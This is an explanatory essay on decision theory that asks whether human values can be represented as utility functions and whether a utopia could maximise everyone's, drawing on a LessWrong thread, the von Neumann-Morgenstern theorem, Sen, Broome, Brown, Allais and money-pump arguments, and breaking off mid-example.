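# Can human values be modelled as a utility function, and could a utopia maximise everyone's?

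## What would it mean for a person to have a utility function?

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for outcomes a person prefers more. Economists use utility functions to explain what people buy and insure, and philosophers use them to define rational choice. Some people also treat them as a complete account of what a person values. People who hold this view often make two bolder claims. The first is that everything a person does, including abandoning a goal they profess, serves some utility function. The second is that a good enough world could maximise everyone's utility function at once.

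Both ideas came up on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, in a comment thread under Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Logical Pinpointing* (2012), an essay about what numbers are. The commenters were arguing over whether values are subjective and whether anyone has reason to heed other people's. One of them drew on game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. This commenter argued that acting as if other people's values mattered is often a winning strategy, and that if cooperation could bring about a utopia that maximises each individual's values, cooperating is in everyone's interest.

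A critic answered that this puts nobody under an obligation. People can decline to play, and they can "opt not to value winning".

The first commenter denied that anyone can do the latter. In the commenter's view, someone who wants to lose, and loses, had a hidden function that "assigned greater utility to a lower apparent utility", and did not truly value what they thought they valued. The commenter treated deciding whether to play as a higher-tier game, which a person wins by deliberately losing the lower one. By the same reasoning, a world that neglects people's "higher-tier or meta utilities" is not maximising their utility, so it is not the utopia in question. The commenter admitted to arguing "a bit by definition" and added that the utopia maximises each person's utility if a maximum exists.

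The critic was not persuaded, because a world that is better on average, or in total, need not be better for each person in it. Supposing that one world could maximise each person's values when those values diverge was "a tall order". A third commenter objected that a prohibition against changing one's own values might be enough to make someone resist the utopia. Calling that prohibition a hidden utility function, the commenter argued, misdescribes human beings, who satisfice, meaning that they take an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. On this account, moral prohibitions are sometimes conditions that an option must meet to count as good enough. The same commenter added that even someone who did have a utility function and maximised it perfectly might value keeping their present values above all else, and would then turn the utopia down.

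How much any of these claims asserts depends on what it takes to have a utility function, and the thread never settles that.

### From rankings to numbers

For Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, utility was pleasure and the absence of pain. Modern theory starts from preference, which means ranking one option or state of the world above another. A person who prefers a holiday ranks it above some alternative, such as a week at home, and doesn't just think it good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces the change to economists around 1900, among them Vilfredo Pareto, who argued that social scientists should confine themselves to comparisons because nobody could accurately measure amounts of pleasure. This reversed the order of explanation, since an economist before Pareto would have said that a person prefers tea to coffee because tea gives them more utility,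 whereas on the later view tea is assigned a higher utility because the person prefers it.

A ≽ B means that a person finds A at least as good as B. Strict preference, A ≻ B, means that A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. Indifference, A ~ B, means that both hold. If there are finitely many options, the person can compare any two of them, and the comparisons are transitive (A ≽ B and B ≽ C imply A ≽ C), then one can number the options from worst to best, with equal numbers for ties. This numbering is an ordinal utility function, the weakest kind. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2, 900 represents the same preferences as 1, 2, 3.

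Ordinal numbers only rank options, so their averages can't show which gamble is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives an example with two pairs of options, one numbered 2 and 4, the other 0 and 5. With even odds within each pair, the averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first pair looks better. But the 5 only marks the top-ranked option, and a 10 would do that equally well. With a 10, the second pair averages 5 and looks better. People rarely know for certain what their choices will lead to, so a theory of choice needs numbers that also measure strength of preference, meaning how large one gap between options is compared with another.

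Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to get such numbers by asking about gambles. The encyclopedia's illustration uses three holidays. A traveller ranks Amsterdam below Bangkok and Bangkok below Cardiff. Offer her either a certain trip to Bangkok or a lottery that sends her to Cardiff with probability p and otherwise to Amsterdam, and adjust p until she is indifferent. Say that happens at p = 3/4. Set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, which is as arbitrary as the fixed points on a thermometer. The lottery's expected utility, meaning the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is

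1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

She is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok, so u(Bangkok) = 3/4 as well. If she had been indifferent at p = 1/10, Bangkok would have been only slightly better than Amsterdam.

These numbers also imply preferences between gambles she has not yet seen. If she can choose between an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam and a 40 per cent chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise, the expected utilities are 0.375 and 0.4, so she should prefer the second gamble. If she prefers the first, no assignment of numbers to the three cities makes all her preferences follow expected utility. The second gamble still has the higher expected utility if we change the scale, using 1, 4 and 5 in place of 0, 3/4 and 1, which gives 2.5 and 2.6. In general, if u represents someone's preferences over gambles, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b. The preferences fix only the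 ratios between the gaps in utility, so we can choose the zero point and the unit freely.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The holiday example assumed that the traveller judges gambles by their expected utility. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem replaces this assumption with four conditions on her preferences, called axioms, that don't involve utility. Let L, M and N be lotteries, counting a guaranteed outcome as a lottery with one prize, and let pL + (1−p)N be the lottery that gives L with probability p and N otherwise.

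- Completeness: for any L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L. The person can compare every pair.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, then there is some probability p for which pL + (1−p)N ~ M. Some mixture of the better and the worse exactly matches what lies between.
- Independence: L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1−p)N ≽ pM + (1−p)N, for every N and every p above 0 and up to 1. Mixing the same third thing into both options, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking alone.

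Preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). Here EU(L) = Σ pᵢu(xᵢ), the sum over L's prizes xᵢ of each prize's probability pᵢ times its utility u(xᵢ). The function u is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

The proof generalises the holiday example. Completeness and transitivity put the outcomes in order, so there is a best and a worst. Continuity means that the person finds each outcome in between exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst. The outcome's utility is the probability of getting the best in that gamble. By independence, each prize in a complicated lottery can be swapped for its matching gamble without changing how good the lottery is. After the swaps, only the best and worst outcomes remain possible, and the total chance of the best equals the average of the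 prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The person prefers the lottery with the better chance of the best outcome, and so ranks lotteries by expected utility.

Continuity can seem outrageous when one of the outcomes is death, since many people say that ten dollars is not worth any risk of dying, however small. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill they had dropped. Objections to completeness and independence are harder to answer, and are best discussed with the evidence about how people choose.

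*Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (2018), a formalisation of the proof for computer checking, confirms that the axioms are both necessary and sufficient for an expected utility function to exist. But the theorem offers no evidence that anybody's preferences obey the axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took over from economics the assumption that people strive for as much utility as they can get, and did not set out to test it. Their *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* traces the problems it discusses to attempts to describe this striving precisely.

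Even for someone who obeys the axioms, the theorem establishes less than the word "utility" suggests. It does not imply that they are selfish, because the outcomes they rank may include other people's happiness. A parent who puts a child's health above their own comfort can satisfy every axiom. The theorem also does not show that people make decisions by calculating, and it provides no way to compare one person's utility with another's. Two travellers could agree on every holiday and every gamble, with Bangkok at 3/4 for both, even if one would love Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it less than the alternatives. We cannot tell from their preferences alone whether sending the first to Cardiff and the second to Bangkok does more good than the reverse. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to add up utilities across a population. The utopia in the LessWrong thread avoids it in one respect,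 since raising each person to their own maximum requires no adding up.

### Three readings of the claim

The sentence "humans have a utility function" can be read as a summary of behaviour. On this reading, preferences are just patterns of choice, and a person has a utility function if one set of numbers fits what they pick. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference through choice and so keep mental states out of economics, and the approach that grew from this is called revealed preference. It assumes little about psychology and almost guarantees completeness, because a person who has to choose between two things ends up choosing one. It has more trouble with options that nobody gets to choose between, which is a problem for an argument about utopia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences gives the example of preferences for "particular configurations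 of Paradise".

Others mean that utility is a real psychological quantity, usually strength of desire, that helps to produce what people do. In *Decision Theory*, a survey chapter, the philosopher Johanna Thoma calls this view realist and contrasts it with a constructivist view, on which utilities are only a convenient way of writing preferences down. In her running example, she is deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat or stay in her home town. Staying has utility 100 for her, while the boat has utility 200 if it is seaworthy and 20 if it is not. If the boat is as likely to be seaworthy as not, its expected utility is 110. Suppose she stays at home anyway. If the numbers measure her desires, she has failed to do what she had most reason to do by her own standards. But if they are meant only to summarise her choices, staying is not a failure, because it shows that the numbers were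 wrong and need revising.

Completeness also becomes a substantive assumption if preferences are judgements in the mind. Thoma observes that someone who has lived in Germany all their life may have no preference between Nebraska and Wyoming and not be indifferent between them either, because they have never considered the question. People could also want some things more strongly than others but still decide by habit or by rule, with nothing in their heads that weights the desires by probability and picks the largest total. Thoma adds that the theorem shows that a person who obeys the axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility, but the same person can be represented in other ways too. Connecting this representation with their actual beliefs and desires takes a further argument.

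On the remaining reading, a utility function is a standard for an idealised person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* treats expected utility this way, as an account of how people should decide, and distinguishes it from the descriptive use common in classical economics. People who fall short of the standard do not refute it. The standard may require only that a person's existing preferences be coherent, or it may be far more demanding and appeal to what the philosopher Richard Arneson calls ideally considered preferences, the ones a person would have after thorough deliberation, with all the relevant information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. The encyclopedia's entry on preferences notes that there seems to be no easy way to work out these ideal preferences from someone's actual preferences and circumstances.

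It is easy to switch between these readings without noticing, as the LessWrong commenters do. The first infers a function from a person's behaviour, then draws a conclusion about what the person "truly" valued, which is a claim about the mind. The third commenter's point about satisficing is also about the mind. Someone who wanted only a summary of behaviour could accept it, provided that the satisficer's choices still fit some set of numbers. For the utopia, it matters whether each person's function describes them as they are or an idealised version of them who may want other things.

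The holiday rankings above are first-order preferences, which are preferences about the world or one's own actions. A smoker's preference for smoking over abstaining is another. A smoker who would rather not have that preference also has a meta-preference, which is a preference about which preferences to have or act on. So does the commenter who would turn down utopia to keep their present values.

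## Can every refusal to pursue a goal be explained by a hidden utility function?

A chess player says she wants to win, reaches a winning position, and then starts playing weak moves on purpose. On the first LessWrong commenter's account, she had a hidden utility function that ranked losing higher. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. She could have played a strong move, and she played a weak one.
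2. People do whatever they most prefer among the options open to them.
3. So she preferred the weak move.
4. To prefer something is to assign it a higher utility.
5. So losing had a higher utility for her than winning, and she did not truly value winning.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. If step 2 is a definition, "prefers" just means "picks", as in revealed preference theory. Steps 3 and 4 then follow, but they only restate the weak move and don't show what she truly valued. If step 2 is a claim about psychology, it could be false, and a man who goes on eating crisps while wishing he would stop looks like a counterexample. Thoma notes that philosophers usually reject defining preference as choice. The definition leaves no room for people to choose against their preferences, and preferences can hardly explain choices if they are nothing more than choices.

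Step 5 is too strong even if we accept the other steps. Someone who sells a piano to pay the rent prefers the money but may still value the piano a great deal.

### A function that fits any behaviour

A defender of hidden utility functions can fall back on a proof that there is always one to be found. Take any person, and let A(h) be what they do after a history h, which is the record of everything they have perceived and done so far. Then assign utilities to whole histories:

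u = 1 if every act in the history is the one that A gives for the record up to that point; u = 0 otherwise.

Whatever a person does, we can define a utility function u that assigns 1 to their actual conduct and 0 to any departure from it. The person then maximises u at every moment.

The AI researcher Daniel Dewey used this construction to show that one can rewrite any agent as a utility maximiser. LessWrong commenters have cited him for the claim that every computable agent (one whose behaviour a computer program could reproduce) has a utility function, and have applied the idea to thermostats and robot vacuum cleaners. The function exists whether or not the agent is computable, so computability matters only to someone who wants to build the maximiser as a machine.

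A stone's behaviour also fits a utility function. If lying on the hillside has utility 1 and everything else has 0, the stone is a perfect maximiser. If rain washes it down the slope, its behaviour fits a function that gives 1 to lying still until the rain comes and rolling afterwards. A simpler function that gives every possible event the same utility would also work, because whatever happens would maximise it.

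We can't use the function to predict what a person will do, because we would have to know what they will do tomorrow to fill in tomorrow's 1s and 0s. Critics on LessWrong objected that the maximiser in the proof chooses an act by copying the original agent, and only then labels that act "1" and performs it. Defenders answered that it still assigns utilities and takes the highest, which is all that "utility maximiser" means. The defenders are right that the function exists, but it would exist whatever the chess player had done, so its existence gives us no reason to think she had some other goal.

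### What would give the claim content

We can make the claim testable by limiting what utility may depend on. If the chess player's utility depends only on the result of the game, then throwing away a won position is strong evidence against her wanting to win. If it may also depend on her acts, such as beating a child at chess, more of her behaviour will be consistent with maximising utility, and if it may depend on the entire history, any behaviour will be.

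The claim also requires one function to cover several situations, so that we can work out the numbers from some choices and use them to predict others, as with the traveller's holidays. A wrong prediction is then evidence against the numbers, whereas the 1-and-0 function fits any choice.

Neither requirement is much use without the other. If every detail of a situation can count as part of the outcome, no outcome ever comes up twice, so nothing we learn about preferences from one choice can be applied to the next.

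The economist Amartya Sen gives the example of a dinner guest who can take the last apple in the fruit basket or take nothing (quoted in full in Bossert and Suzumura's *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, 2008). Out of good manners, she takes nothing, but she would have taken an apple if there had been two. She isn't confused, yet no assignment of numbers to "nothing" and "this apple" fits both choices, since the first requires u(nothing) > u(apple) and the second requires u(apple) ≥ u(nothing). In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen concludes that we cannot tell whether someone's choices are consistent from the choices alone. We also need something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

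The natural repair is to describe the outcomes more finely, so that taking the last apple and taking an apple while another remains are different outcomes. If the first has a utility of 0, going without has 1 and the second has 2, the guest maximises utility. This redescription is useful because it lets us predict that she will also leave the last pear, and that she will help herself once the host refills the basket. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, adds that preferences may depend on how a choice comes about, including who makes it. For example, a guest who would never reach for the last apple might be glad if the host handed it to her.

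Another of Sen's cases looks similar but can be explained without adding new outcomes. A man accepts an acquaintance's invitation to come in for tea. Had the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine, the man would have gone home. He learns something about the house from the menu, meaning the set of options open to him. Bossert and Suzumura point out that he cares about having tea in a house free of drugs, and the offer of cocaine removes that possibility. His ranking of the possible evenings stays the same, and only his beliefs change.

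Describing options in more detail can also remove the inconsistency from preferences that nobody would want to defend. Thoma considers someone who prefers b to a, c to b, and a to c, a cycle that transitivity rules out. But if we call the first a "a when the alternative is b" and the last "a when the alternative is c", the cycle disappears. If we can always redescribe options this way, transitivity rules out no preferences.

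As a remedy, the philosopher John Broome proposes that we treat two outcomes as different only if someone could rationally prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice might explain that staying at home after turning down mountaineering makes him look like a coward, while staying at home after turning down Rome does not. Under Broome's rule, these count as different outcomes only if a rational person could care about that difference. The apple example passes easily, since it is reasonable to mind taking the last of something. "An apple on Tuesday" and "an apple on Wednesday" would not count as different unless there were some reason to care about the day.

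Under Broome's rule, we can't read utility functions off behaviour alone, because we need a view about which concerns are reasonable before we can say whether someone has a utility function at all. Thoma describes two less demanding alternatives. James Dreier would treat two outcomes as different whenever the person actually prefers one to the other in some circumstances. Philip Pettit would treat them as different when they differ in some quality the person cares about, provided that we can establish that she cares about it without relying on the preferences in dispute. Pettit's condition seems the most useful for the chess player. If a player says she was sparing a child's feelings, we can check whether she spares children's feelings elsewhere.

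One can also accept that expected utility theory rules out no behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory describes this as treating the theory as a way of organising what we know about a person's beliefs and desires, rather than as a test. That position is coherent, but someone who takes it cannot present the chess player's hidden utility function as a discovery, because nothing the player did could have shown that there wasn't one.

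### "I will not lie, even to prevent two lies"

Prohibitions are a hard case because the person seems to refuse to weigh anything up. Consider a woman who will not lie, even if one lie from her would stop two other people from lying. We might try to give her the function

u = −(number of lies anyone tells).

This gets her wrong. Lying scores −1 and refusing scores −2, so a maximiser of this function would lie. Suppose that her own lies weigh more:

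u = −10 × (her own lies) − (other people's lies).

Now lying scores −10 and refusing still scores −2, so she refuses. The ranking is now relative to the person who holds it, an approach that Sen and Douglas Portmore have both taken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* illustrates it with Abe, who can break one of his own promises to prevent Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he has good reason to want his promise kept even if Bert and Carl break theirs, while a bystander has no such reason.

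With a weight of 10, the woman would still lie to prevent eleven lies by other people, and a larger weight only raises the number needed. She would also lie today to keep herself from lying twice next week, because −10 beats −20. If she means her prohibition strictly, she will do neither. In *Structures of Normative Theories* (1993), Dreier proposed that absolute prohibitions take priority over everything else, so that we compare two outcomes by her lies first and consider anything else only to break a tie. The version in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* has each person give infinite disvalue to her own lies, and allows value to vary with the time as well as with the person. This lets her refuse to lie today even to prevent her own lies next week, because today she can rank today's honesty first. But next week she will rank next week's honesty first, so she now has a succession of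 utility functions instead of one hidden function.

Absolute priority also causes problems when outcomes are uncertain. The encyclopedia's entry on decision theory uses the example of a prohibition on killing innocent people. Many acts carry some small chance of killing someone, including a drive to the shops. A person who gave absolute priority to avoiding that chance would have to choose every route and errand to minimise it, and her other concerns would only break ties. Her preferences would violate the continuity axiom, which requires that some small enough risk of the worst outcome always be worth taking, so no expected utility function fits her. A ban on lying may avoid this problem, since speakers usually know whether they are lying.

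Can one rewrite every rule as a ranking, given enough ingenuity? Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, answers no. His target is the claim that every moral theory is at bottom an instruction to bring about the best outcome, once we choose a suitable account of "best". He models a moral theory as a list of which options are permissible for each person on each menu, and counts the rewriting as successful if exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds puts just those options at the top of every menu. He proves that this works if and only if the theory meets three conditions:

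- Agent neutrality: the same options are permissible whoever is choosing.
- No moral dilemmas: every menu contains at least one permissible option.
- Dominance: if x is permissible and y is not on some menu that contains both, then y is not permissible on any menu that contains x.

The woman's rule is not agent-neutral. If she and her neighbour each had to choose between a world in which she lies and one in which her neighbour lies, then under the rule she should choose the second and her neighbour should choose the first. Brown concludes that a theory like this gives each person a different thing to maximise. That matters to someone defending a single standard of goodness, but it doesn't count against hidden utility functions, because their defenders already allow each person to have their own.

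The ban on dilemmas does carry over. Suppose the woman also refuses ever to betray a secret, and someone asks her a question whose answer even her silence would reveal. Every option is now forbidden to her. A utility function always ranks at least one option in a finite set highest, so it cannot express that she finds them all unacceptable. She will still do something, and an observer who records only her choices will not see that she found every option unacceptable. She might reveal this by apologising afterwards, or by taking trouble beforehand to avoid such questions.

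Even a successful rewriting does not explain why the person acts. In the encyclopedia's entry on consequentializing, a believer holds that lying is wrong because God forbids it, while on the rewritten theory lying is wrong because outcomes in which one breaks a commandment rank lower. The two views give the same verdict on every act. Brown deliberately leaves out reasons and considers only which acts a theory permits. If we apply the method to people, a ranking that matches the woman's conduct does not show that she was pursuing a goal.

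Bossert and Suzumura separate rules from preferences. In their model, a norm forbids certain options on certain menus, and the person chooses the best of those that remain. The dinner guest always prefers an apple to nothing, but a norm forbids her to take the last one. If we know the norm beforehand, we can test this explanation by checking whether a single ranking places her choice from every menu at least as high as every other option the norm allows. But Bossert and Suzumura put almost no limit on what a norm may forbid. A norm that forbids everything except what the person did will fit any behaviour, as the 1-and-0 function does. Explaining the chess player's behaviour by a rule therefore requires evidence just as much as explaining it by a goal does.

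### Taking what is good enough

The third LessWrong commenter contrasted hidden utility functions with satisficing. This idea comes from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, who pictured people looking at options one after another and stopping at the first that meets their standard.

A common reply is that such people maximise after all, once we count the cost of searching. The reply is sometimes exactly right. Suppose that the flats on the market are worth anything from 0 to 100 to a tenant, with every value equally likely, and that each viewing costs her 2 in time and bother. She takes the first flat worth at least 80. If she has already found one worth t, another viewing has a probability of (100 − t)/100 of turning up something better, and the improvement would then average (100 − t)/2. Her expected gain is the product of the two,

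(100 − t)²/200,

which at t = 80 comes to 2, just what the viewing costs. Below 80 it pays to keep looking and above 80 it doesn't, so her rough standard of "good enough" is the best policy available to her.

We can test whether that is a coincidence by changing the cost of a viewing. If each viewing costs 0.5, the best stopping point rises to 90, and if each costs 8, it falls to 60. A tenant who is balancing cost against benefit will move her standard accordingly. One who has a fixed idea of a decent flat will probably stay near 80, at least until a long run of good or bad luck changes her mind. So the reply is a claim about particular people, and it will be false of some of them.

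There is also a more general answer. To work out the figure of 80, the tenant would have to know how good the flats she has not seen are likely to be, and the calculation itself takes time. If we count that time too, she has to work out how long to spend on the calculation, and so on without end. At some point she has to stop without having shown that stopping is best. A defender can say that habit or experience has tuned her standard, so that she behaves as if she had done the sum. That may be so, but then "maximising" describes how well her habit works, and she need not have been aiming to maximise anything.

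Search costs can't explain why people knowingly take the lesser of two options when the better one is equally easy to get. Brown gives a made-up moral theory that permits such choices, on which an option is acceptable if it contains at least 80 per cent as much well-being as each alternative. With options worth 100, 80 and 120, the cut-off is 96, so 100 is acceptable and 80 is not. With a 60 in place of the 120, the cut-off drops to 80 and both are acceptable. If acceptable options are those with the highest utility, the option worth 100 has to beat the option worth 80 on the first menu and tie with it on the second. This violates dominance, and no single ranking can produce both results.

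One could let the value of an option depend on the menu. Brown rejects this because comparisons between options on different menus would then make no difference to what is right, so many rankings would fit equally well and none would be *the* ranking of outcomes. The problem for a hidden utility function is more practical. If each menu has its own numbers, we can't learn anything about one menu from another.

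A fixed standard is easier to fit with a utility function. If every flat worth at least 80 has utility 1 and the rest have utility 0, the tenant who takes any acceptable flat is maximising utility. But this function implies that she is indifferent between a flat worth 81 and one worth 99. If the landlord offers to swap the first for the second at no cost and she accepts at once, the function does not describe her preferences correctly.

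People who don't maximise a utility function can still choose predictably. Manzini and Mariotti (2005) studied a procedure in which a person draws up a shortlist by one criterion and then chooses from it by another. They showed that records of choices can be tested for this procedure, much as economists test for utility maximisation. Suppose a tenant rules out any flat that costs over £300 a month more than another on offer, then takes the largest of those left. The flats available are a large one for £1,400, a medium one for £1,200 and a small one for £1,000. When offered them in pairs, she will choose the large flat over the medium one, the medium over the small, and the small over the large. No utility function fits those choices, but we can predict all of them from her procedure, as well as her choice of the medium flat when she sees all three together.

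### Why did the chess player stop trying?

Suppose the chess player has been playing a ten-year-old boy with a heavy cold for four hours, and she stops playing her best. She may have a hidden goal of keeping the boy in the club, and think that a win will encourage him. She may be following a rule against pressing an opponent who is ill. Or her will may have given out. She still wants to win, but she is tired and irritable and has started playing moves she knows are careless.

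All three fit what she has done so far. They come apart over what she would do next.

| Further choice | Hidden goal | Rule | Lapse of will |
|---|---|---|---|
| She learns that the boy is leaving the club whatever happens | Plays to win | Still holds back | Goes on playing carelessly |
| She meets the boy again when he is well and she is rested | Holds back | Plays to win | Plays to win |
| Someone offers her a large prize for winning | Plays to win if the prize is big enough | Still holds back | May pull herself together |
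| The organiser offers a coffee break | Comes back and holds back | Comes back and holds back if the boy is still ill | Comes back and plays to win |
| Before the next tournament, she can ask for shorter games | Has no reason to ask | Has no reason to ask | Asks |

We have good reason to attribute the hidden goal to her if it also explains things we did not introduce it to explain. For example, she might lend the boy books or stay behind to go through the game with him. Even then, it is wrong to say that she did not truly value winning, because she gave it up for something she valued more.

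It can be hard to tell whether someone is following a rule or pursuing a goal. If a player refuses to press sick opponents, a defender of hidden utility functions may say that she gives great weight to not pressing them. This predicts the same choices as a rule would, unless somebody finds a prize large enough to change her mind. If nobody can, her choices won't settle which explanation is right. The remaining evidence is about how she thinks, such as whether she was tempted by the prize but turned it down, or never considered it.

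The defender needs a longer explanation for the lapse. On this account, during the fourth hour the player got more utility from careless play than from winning. But she also asks for shorter games, to stop herself doing the same thing again. One utility function can cover both if it includes a clause about tiredness, and perhaps another about the time of day. The encyclopedia's entry on decision theory suggests judging such accounts by how well they balance fit and simplicity, and each added clause improves the fit but makes the account less simple. If the player takes the coffee, comes back and wins, and then asks the organiser for shorter games, the simpler account is that she wanted to win all along but for a while failed to act on it.

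## Do people's choices fit a utility function, and does reason require them to?

If a utility function must keep the same numbers from one choice to the next, we can check people's choices against it. In the best-known test, the economist Maurice Allais asked people to choose between gambles. Each gamble can be pictured as drawing one of 100 numbered tickets to decide the prize.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
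|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Offered A or B, many people take the certain million. Offered C or D, many of the same people take D, since both gambles will probably pay nothing and D has the bigger prize. Set u(nothing) = 0. Someone who prefers A to B and follows expected utility must have

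u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.89 u($1m), so 0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m).

But preferring D to C requires 0.10 u($5m) > 0.11 u($1m). No numbers satisfy both, however cautious the person is about money.

These choices break the independence axiom, which requires people to ignore the part that two gambles share. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D. If we cover up that column, A is identical to C, and B to D. People who choose this way can still have complete and transitive preferences. Someone who ranks the gambles A, B, D, C has an ordinal utility function over gambles, but it doesn't average the utilities of the prizes.

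A defender can redescribe the outcomes, as with the dinner guest's apple, by saying that getting nothing hurts more if you turned down a certain million. Suppose u($1m) = 1, u($5m) = 1.2, and getting nothing has a utility of −2 in B but 0 in C and D. Then A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.12 + 0.89 − 0.02 = 0.99, while D still beats C by 0.12 to 0.11. The choices now fit a utility function, but the redescription explains them only if the person also dreads that kind of regret in other choices.

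Daniel Ellsberg's example suggests that people's choices may not fit a consistent set of probabilities either. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference suggests that they think red is more likely than black, and the second suggests the reverse. Economists call this ambiguity aversion, a dislike of betting when the odds are unknown.

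### Testing whole records of choices

Allais and Ellsberg designed their questions to catch people out. Economists also test longer series of ordinary-looking choices, usually by giving people a budget to spend as prices change.

Suppose that on Monday coffee costs £2 a cup and tea £1, and a woman spends £10 on four coffees and two teas. On Tuesday the prices swap, and she spends £10 on two coffees and four teas. She could have bought Tuesday's drinks on Monday for £8, and Monday's drinks on Tuesday for £8, so each day she turned down the other day's drinks even though they were cheaper. If she always prefers more to drink, no utility function fits both choices.

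The standard measure of such inconsistency is economist Sydney Afriat's critical cost efficiency index. To calculate it, we shrink every budget by the same proportion until the contradictions disappear. Here that happens at £8, because with any less she could not have afforded the drinks she passed over. Her index is 0.8, where 1 means perfect consistency.

*Who is More Rational?*, by Choi, Kariv and colleagues, reports a large field experiment of this kind with members of a Dutch research panel. Consistency varied considerably from person to person, and was higher among people with high incomes, people with more education, men, and younger people. So how closely a utility function fits choices of this kind depends on the person.

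Even a perfect score shows only a limited kind of consistency. If one budget is larger than another at every price, choices from the two can't contradict each other, so almost anyone will pass an undemanding test. The index also checks only whether some utility function fits the choices, not whether that function follows expected utility, so Allais's subjects could score 1. Echenique's *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021) questions the usual reading of a low score as wasted income, and shows that the index can rate someone with less stable preferences as the more rational of two people.

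Other inconsistencies appear when researchers ask the same question in two ways. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971 that people's choices between gambles can conflict with the prices they put on them. For example, a man might choose a safe bet with a nine in ten chance of £10 over a long shot with a one in ten chance of £90, but set his lowest selling prices at £7 for the safe bet and £10 for the long shot. If those prices are what the bets are worth to him, his preferences form a circle: he prefers the safe bet to the long shot, values the long shot at £10, prefers £10 to £7, and values the safe bet at £7.

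*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) cites an argument by Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok that preference reversals are consistent with rational choice if preferences are incomplete. The man may have no exact price for either bet. Perhaps anything from £6 to £9 seems acceptable for the safe bet, and anything from £5 to £13 for the long shot. When he has to name a price, he picks one from each range. On this account his preferences aren't circular, but he still has no single utility function. A defender of utility functions would do better to show that his prices were mistakes, for example by finding that he corrects them once he sees the conflict.

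### A hidden utility function in one part of the brain?

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser suggested on LessWrong that people might be inconsistent because several systems in the brain contribute to each choice, and that one of those systems might have a coherent utility function that the others obscure. He drew on a 2011 chapter by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, which describes three ways the brain assigns values to options before choosing.

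The model-based system learns how the world responds to actions, then works out what to do by looking ahead through possible sequences of events, which takes a lot of computation. The model-free system only stores how well an action has turned out before. If a rat has learned to press a lever for cheese and someone then poisons the cheese, the model-based system can work out that pressing is no longer worthwhile, while the model-free system goes on favouring the lever until new experience changes the stored value. The Pavlovian system produces built-in reactions, such as approaching food and withdrawing from threats. In a 1986 experiment by Wayne Hershberger, animals kept approaching food even though it receded when they approached and came closer when they retreated.

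Muehlhauser thought that on reflection he might accept the model-based system's preferences as his values and treat the other two systems as approximations that take less computation. He hoped this would help with coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal to act on what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. Yudkowsky was suspicious of so convenient an answer, and imagined someone pointing out afterwards that love and friendship were actually in the other two systems.

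The worry is reasonable, because a father who picks up his crying baby usually does so without thinking through possible futures, and his tenderness is still his own. Another reader pointed out that natural selection could act only on what the systems produced together, so there is no particular reason to trust one of them by itself. Muehlhauser acknowledged that nobody knew whether the model-based system used anything like a coherent utility function.

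The boundaries between the systems have also become less clear. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that a lever signalled a squirt of unpleasantly strong salt water, and the rats learned to avoid it. The researchers then used drugs to give the rats an appetite for salt they had never had before. The rats went straight to the lever and nibbled it, before they had tasted the salt again. A value stored from past experience would have kept them away. Neuroscientists still find it useful to distinguish planning from habit, but a scheme for extracting one system's values works only if the systems can be separated. A Pavlovian reaction that adjusts at once to a new bodily need is hard to separate from the other systems.

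### Why a cycle can cost money

People whose choices fit no utility function may be making mistakes. The usual argument for this relies on money pumps, in which a person makes a series of trades, each acceptable to them, and ends up with less than they could have kept.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes an academic in 1955 whose dean offers a full professorship at $5,000. The academic prefers this to an associate professorship at $5,500, and prefers the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because each step up in prestige is worth a small pay cut. But the academic also prefers the assistant post to the full professorship, because it pays much more. The dean charges $20 to swap the full professorship for the assistant post, another $20 to swap that for the associate post, and another $20 to swap back to the full professorship, which leaves the academic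 with the original post and $60 poorer.

Someone who knew about all three offers could escape. The academic would see that accepting the associate post leads to paying for the full professorship again, and would stop at the assistant post. But the dean can change the order of the offers:

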